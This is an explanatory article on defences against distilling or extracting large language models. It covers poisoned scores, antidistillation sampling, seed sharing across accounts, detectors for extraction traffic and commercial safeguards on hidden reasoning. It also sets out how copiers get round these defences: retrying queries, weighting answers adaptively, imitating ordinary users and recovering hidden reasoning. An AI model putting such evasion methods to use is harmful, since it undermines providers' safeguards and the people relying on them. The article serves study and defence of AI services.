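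Removing the working was the only defence that greatly reduced what the student learned, but it also made the service nearly useless to honest users with mathematics questions. This is odd, because deleting the steps from a finished solution shouldn't make its answer wrong. The procedure may often have lost or garbled the answer as well. If so, the student trained on bad data, and its drop to 31.4% overstates the benefit of hiding the working.

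Jiang's copier asked each question once and trained on every reply. A copier who could check the mathematics would throw the wrong answers away.

### Poisoned scores and the nasty teacher

Earlier defences protected image classifiers by altering their confidence scores. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to a 2019 method by Orekondy and colleagues, now known as prediction poisoning. The method returns false scores designed to distort the copy's training gradient as much as possible.

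A service could change the photograph's scores from 0.84 for cat, 0.11 for dog and 0.04 for rabbit to 0.50, 0.05 and 0.45, keeping cat on top. If a student starts with a probability of 1/3 for each class, the gradient for the rabbit logit is then 0.33 − 0.45 = −0.12, so training raises that logit, whereas training on the original scores would lower it. Users who need only the top class still get the same answer, but anyone who relies on the scores gets misleading ones.

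In 2021 Ma and colleagues built the deception into the model itself. Their "nasty teacher" trains on

loss = C(y, p) − ω · T² · KL(p, p₀)

where p is the nasty teacher's scores, p₀ an ordinary teacher's scores, and KL a measure of how far apart they are. The first term keeps the correct class on top. The second rewards disagreement with the ordinary teacher, and ω sets its weight. The resulting model gives a few wrong classes scores almost as high as the right one, and the rest almost nothing.

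Jandial, Khasbage and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling the Undistillable*, showed that students could still learn from such a teacher. One of their methods softens the scores at a temperature of 50 or more, then mixes in the correct label. Suppose the logits are 10 for the correct class, 9.8 for a false rival and 0 for a third class. At a temperature of 4, the probabilities are about 0.49, 0.47 and 0.04, so the rival nearly matches the correct class. At 50, they are about 0.36, 0.35 and 0.29. An equal mixture with the correct label gives about 0.68, 0.18 and 0.15, so the correct class clearly leads and the third class has a larger share than it did at a temperature of 4. The team reports that its methods improved learning from nasty teachers by up to 68.63%. This method requires scores and correct labels, which many copiers lack.

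### Antidistillation sampling

A language-model service that returns only text has no scores to poison, so it has to alter the words. In 2025 Savani and colleagues proposed antidistillation sampling (ADS), which changes the random draw that picks each token. The provider keeps a small model, the proxy, to stand in for the unknown student. For each possible next token t, ADS calculates

score(t) = ln p(t)/T + λ · (∇L · ∇ln q(t))

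Here p is the teacher's probability, q the proxy's, T the temperature and λ the strength of the defence. L is the proxy's loss on a task the provider wants to protect, such as mathematics. The gradient ∇L points in the direction that increases this loss fastest, and ∇ln q(t) is the direction in which training on token t would move the proxy's weights. If the two point in similar directions, their dot product is positive and training on t would make the proxy worse at the protected task, so ADS makes t more likely.

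Calculating a separate gradient for every token would be too slow. ADS estimates the product by comparing the proxy with a version whose weights are shifted by a small step ε along ∇L:

∇L · ∇ln q(t) ≈ (ln q′(t) − ln q(t))/ε

A token gets a bonus if the slightly damaged proxy, q′, assigns it a higher probability than the normal proxy does. For example, suppose the teacher's probabilities for three tokens are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1. If ADS adds 1 to only the second token's score, the probabilities become about 0.40, 0.54 and 0.07.

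*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) summarises the original results as a drop of about 40% in the student's accuracy for a 20% drop in the teacher's. Honest users therefore get more wrong answers, and some of the altered solutions contain long repetitions.

### Students that choose what to learn from

The original tests of ADS assumed a student that gives equal weight to every answer it collects. Allouah and colleagues treated the problem as a game in which the provider alters the answers and the student then decides which to focus on. Their adaptive student estimates how much it would improve on a set of test problems by training on each answer. It gives an answer with estimated value v a weight proportional to exp(ηv), where η controls how selective the student is. If there are only two answers, with ηv of 2 and 0, their weights are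 0.88 and 0.12. A solution that ends up repeating one word endlessly gets very little weight.

The team also proposed a cheaper defence, which they call Product-of-Experts. It picks each token with a probability proportional to

p(t)^(1−γ) · q(t)^γ

where γ sets the proxy's influence. If the teacher gives two tokens 0.9 and 0.1, the proxy gives them 0.5 each, and γ is 0.65, the result is about 0.68 and 0.32. The defence suppresses tokens that the teacher favours much more strongly than the proxy does, since these are likely to reflect skills the student lacks.

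The teacher was a 7-billion-parameter model and the student had about 3 billion. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K.

| Defence | Teacher | Passive student | Adaptive student | Time to generate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87 | 57 | 57 | 1.0 |
| ADS | 82 | 34 | 52 | 2.9 |
| Product-of-Experts | 82 | 39 | 49 | 1.6 |

ADS lowered the passive student's score by 23 points but the adaptive student's by only about 5, roughly as much as it lowered the teacher's. The pattern was similar on the harder MATH problems, where both defences cut the passive student's score from 15% to 9% and the adaptive student recovered to 13%.

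Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the teacher's reasoning as easier to follow under Product-of-Experts. A person who rated 30 of the same solutions without knowing their source mostly agreed. With either defence in place, the adaptive student still learned most of what it would have learned without one. This student used only answers it already had, so a copier who also chose new questions could do better.

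### Why the query budget matters

Libon and colleagues separate two limits on a copier: the number of different questions available and the total number of queries. Earlier evaluations asked each question once, so they treated the two limits as the same number.

Suppose a defended teacher answers 70% of problems correctly. With one query per problem, 30% of the student's training examples are wrong. If the copier can recognise wrong answers and retry each problem up to twice, and the errors are independent, only 0.3³, or 2.7%, stay wrong. This takes an average of 1 + 0.3 + 0.09 = 1.39 queries per problem. Real errors aren't independent, because some problems are harder than others, but a defence that spoils answers is still much weaker when the copier can ask again.

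Libon and colleagues tested this on ADS with 5,231 school mathematics problems, at five defense strengths that kept the teacher at least 70% accurate. Deleting repeated passages from the collected answers recovered much of the lost student accuracy without extra queries. When the total stayed at 5,231 queries, retrying added almost nothing, because each retry used a query that could have gone to another problem. With twice as many queries, students of the three most weakly defended teachers did almost as well as students of an undefended one.

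At the stronger settings, students needed more queries to recover, but honest customers would also have to ask more often to get a correct answer. The team therefore gave the copier as many attempts, on average, as an honest customer would need, and the student recovered almost completely. A provider can't easily limit retries enough to block this copier without frustrating its customers.

Letting customers choose the first word of the answer raised the student's accuracy by about 5 more points. Anthropic removed this option from its newer models, starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, while DeepSeek still offered it.

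All these tests used problems whose answers a program can check. Retrying should help less with essays or legal advice, where a copier can't easily tell which answers are good.

### Sharing random numbers between accounts

Diao and colleagues proposed a defence called LADS, which controls the seed, the starting number for the random draws that pick each token. LADS chooses the seed from the topic of the request and the number of requests the account has already made on that topic. A customer with one account still gets independent answers from the original model. But if 50 accounts each send their third question on the same topic, all 50 answers use the same random numbers and tend to resemble each other.

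This makes having many accounts less useful. The theoretical bound on a student's error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of independent examples. Fifty accounts with 20,000 queries each would normally supply a million examples. If every account received the same 20,000 answers, the bound would be about seven times (√50) as large.

The team tested LADS on language models with a 397-billion-parameter Qwen teacher and three smaller students:

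| Test | Student | Before distillation | Ordinary distillation | With LADS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama, 8 billion | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-Math, 7 billion | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% |
| MATH | Llama, 8 billion | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% |
| MATH | DeepSeek-Math, 7 billion | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% |
| Programming | Qwen, 7 billion | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% |

The students kept between 56% and 81% of their usual gain. The experiment probably favours the defence, because the copier sent ten versions of every question, which is when shared random numbers produce the most repetition. On images, a standard measure of error in the student's pictures rose from 8.5 to 29.8 when the accounts shared all their randomness, but only to 9.2 when they shared less.

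Diao and colleagues acknowledge that LADS may work less well against a copier who asks about many topics, and they didn't test it against a copier who adapts to it. LADS can also make answers less varied for honest organisations that use many accounts, such as research groups running large evaluations. The team suggests giving such organisations separate access.

### Three defences against three ways of copying

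Most evaluations test a defence against only one simple way of training the copy. In October 2026, Liu, Zhao and colleagues compared three in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* The original had 72 billion parameters, the copy started from a 7-billion-parameter model of the same family, and each method used 1,000 queries. The first method trained the copy directly on the original's answers. The second asked follow-up questions about earlier answers. The third trained the copy directly, then taught it to prefer the original's answers to its own.

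Besides ADS, the team tested two other methods. DOGe retrains the teacher's last layer to make its outputs less useful to a proxy student, and the other method has a model rewrite each answer. The table gives the copies' average accuracy on six tests.

| Copying method | No defence | ADS | DOGe | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct training | 57.6% | 56.8% | 56.6% | 57.3% |
| Follow-up questions | 63.3% | 59.8% | 63.8% | 62.6% |
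| Preference training | 57.7% | 58.3% | 57.5% | 57.1% |

The largest drop was 3.5 points, and in two cases the copy did slightly better with the defence than without it. However, the copies may have gained so little from the original's answers that a defence had little to remove. In the same benchmark's tests with Llama models, direct training reached 60.7% with 100 queries and 60.5% with 10,000, so the original's answers seem to have added hardly any accuracy.

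The benchmark also covered methods that hide a statistical signal in the answers so the owner can later recognise a copy. Such a signal can't prevent copying, but it could provide evidence for a lawsuit. The signals could not be reliably detected in models trained on the answers. A separate test looks for copies by comparing a suspect model's answers with those of the original. More often than not, it rated unrelated models as likelier copies than the real ones.

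### Why volume gives a copier away

A request for help with a mathematics problem looks the same whether it comes from a student or from someone trying to copy the model. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic gave the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Any business might send such a prompt once, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts are much harder to explain as ordinary use.

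Suppose 10% of ordinary requests are about mathematics, but 30% of a copier's are. A single mathematics question is almost no evidence of copying. Among 1,500 ordinary requests, about 150 would be about mathematics, and the count would rarely differ from that by more than 23. If a copier sent all 1,500, the count would be about 450. If the copier sent only 10% of them, the expected count would be 180, which is still unusual for ordinary traffic. If it sent 5%, the expected count would be 165, well within the normal range.

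Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, apply this idea to the full range of meanings in a batch of requests. Their detector, published in June, turns each request into a list of numbers so that requests with similar meanings have similar lists. It then compares a new batch, A, with past ordinary traffic, B:

difference = (average similarity within A) + (average similarity within B) − 2 · (average similarity between A and B)

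The difference is close to zero if both batches come from the same mixture of requests. The detector raises an alarm when the difference is larger than 95% of the differences between pairs of ordinary batches, so it needs no examples of copying. The team tested it on 14 combinations of copying and ordinary requests, in batches of 1,500.

| Copier's share of the batch | Batches flagged |
|---|---|
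| None | 0.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
| 25% or more | 100% |

A rival method detected 70.5% of copiers' batches at the 5% significance level but also flagged 14.2% of honest ones. Even a false-alarm rate of 0.3% could be a burden if copying is rare. If 10 of 10,000 batches came from copiers, a detector with that rate would flag about 30 honest batches, so even if it caught all 10 copiers' batches, three-quarters of its alarms would be false.

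The detector also depends on clean records of ordinary traffic. When copiers had supplied 5% of the reference requests, it flagged 62.7% of honest batches. When copiers in one test tried to look like ordinary users, detection at the 5% level fell from 84% to 70%, but the copy's accuracy also fell, from 76% to 67%.

These results may not carry over to a general chatbot. Much of the ordinary traffic in the tests came from narrow collections, such as film reviews, which are easy to distinguish from other text. The October benchmark by Liu and colleagues used more varied traffic and batches of only 50 requests. The same detector caught every batch in that benchmark from the copier who asked follow-up questions, but none from the copier who used a fixed list made up mostly of real users' requests. It raised no false alarms, but the test included only four honest batches.

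### Safeguards in use

Commercial providers mainly protect reasoning traces. OpenAI shows customers only summaries of its reasoning models' traces, and Anthropic did the same with Claude 4, according to Libon and colleagues. Showing only summaries, together with the restrictions on token scores, leaves copiers with less to train on, but it also prevents honest users from checking how a model reached its answer. Allouah and colleagues found, on school mathematics, that a student model can still learn a good deal from summaries. Libon and colleagues also cite leaked source code for Anthropic's programming assistant, which showed that the service added invented tools to the model's instructions.

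Hiding a model's reasoning traces has not always kept them secret. According to the Substack newsletter weijinresearch, researchers recovered hidden reasoning from commercial services in 2026.

Anthropic returns Claude's reasoning in encrypted blocks, which customers' software sends back with the next request so that Claude can use its earlier work. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the service rejects a block if the earlier messages, tools or instructions have changed. The check applies to all API customers using Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and to accounts created since 31 August 2026 using several other models. Most of these models also ignore blocks from unrelated accounts.

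The rule can break legitimate software that shortens long conversations or changes the available tools partway through. Developers can have the service discard the affected blocks, but Claude then loses that reasoning and may use significantly more tokens.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports an internal test in which automated attackers tried to recover protected reasoning. They succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. The improvement is large for the attacks OpenAI tried, but the test doesn't measure how much outsiders took from either model.

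After the campaigns against Claude, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) gave early evidence that new measures had cut the data copiers collected by around 90% to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that copiers extracted 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before. Anthropic controls how reasoning moves between accounts and uses a two-stage classifier to block extraction attempts. It also bans or limits persistent offenders and bills them for blocked queries, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Anthropic said it had turned away significant revenue as a result.

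The company says its false positive rate is below 0.1%. If that rate is per request, a business that sends a million legitimate requests could have up to 1,000 of them blocked.

The 90% to 99% figure measures the data taken, not the quality of the copies. It covers only the extraction of reasoning that Anthropic recognises, and anyone with an account can still get final answers. The remaining data could still be useful. The exchanges Anthropic had reported by September contained perhaps 950 billion tokens, by the previous section's rough estimate. Between 1% and 10% of that would be 9.5 to 95 billion tokens, and DeepSeek trained its six students on roughly 4 billion. The comparison is loose because the 950 billion covers whole exchanges, while Anthropic's percentage covers only reasoning.
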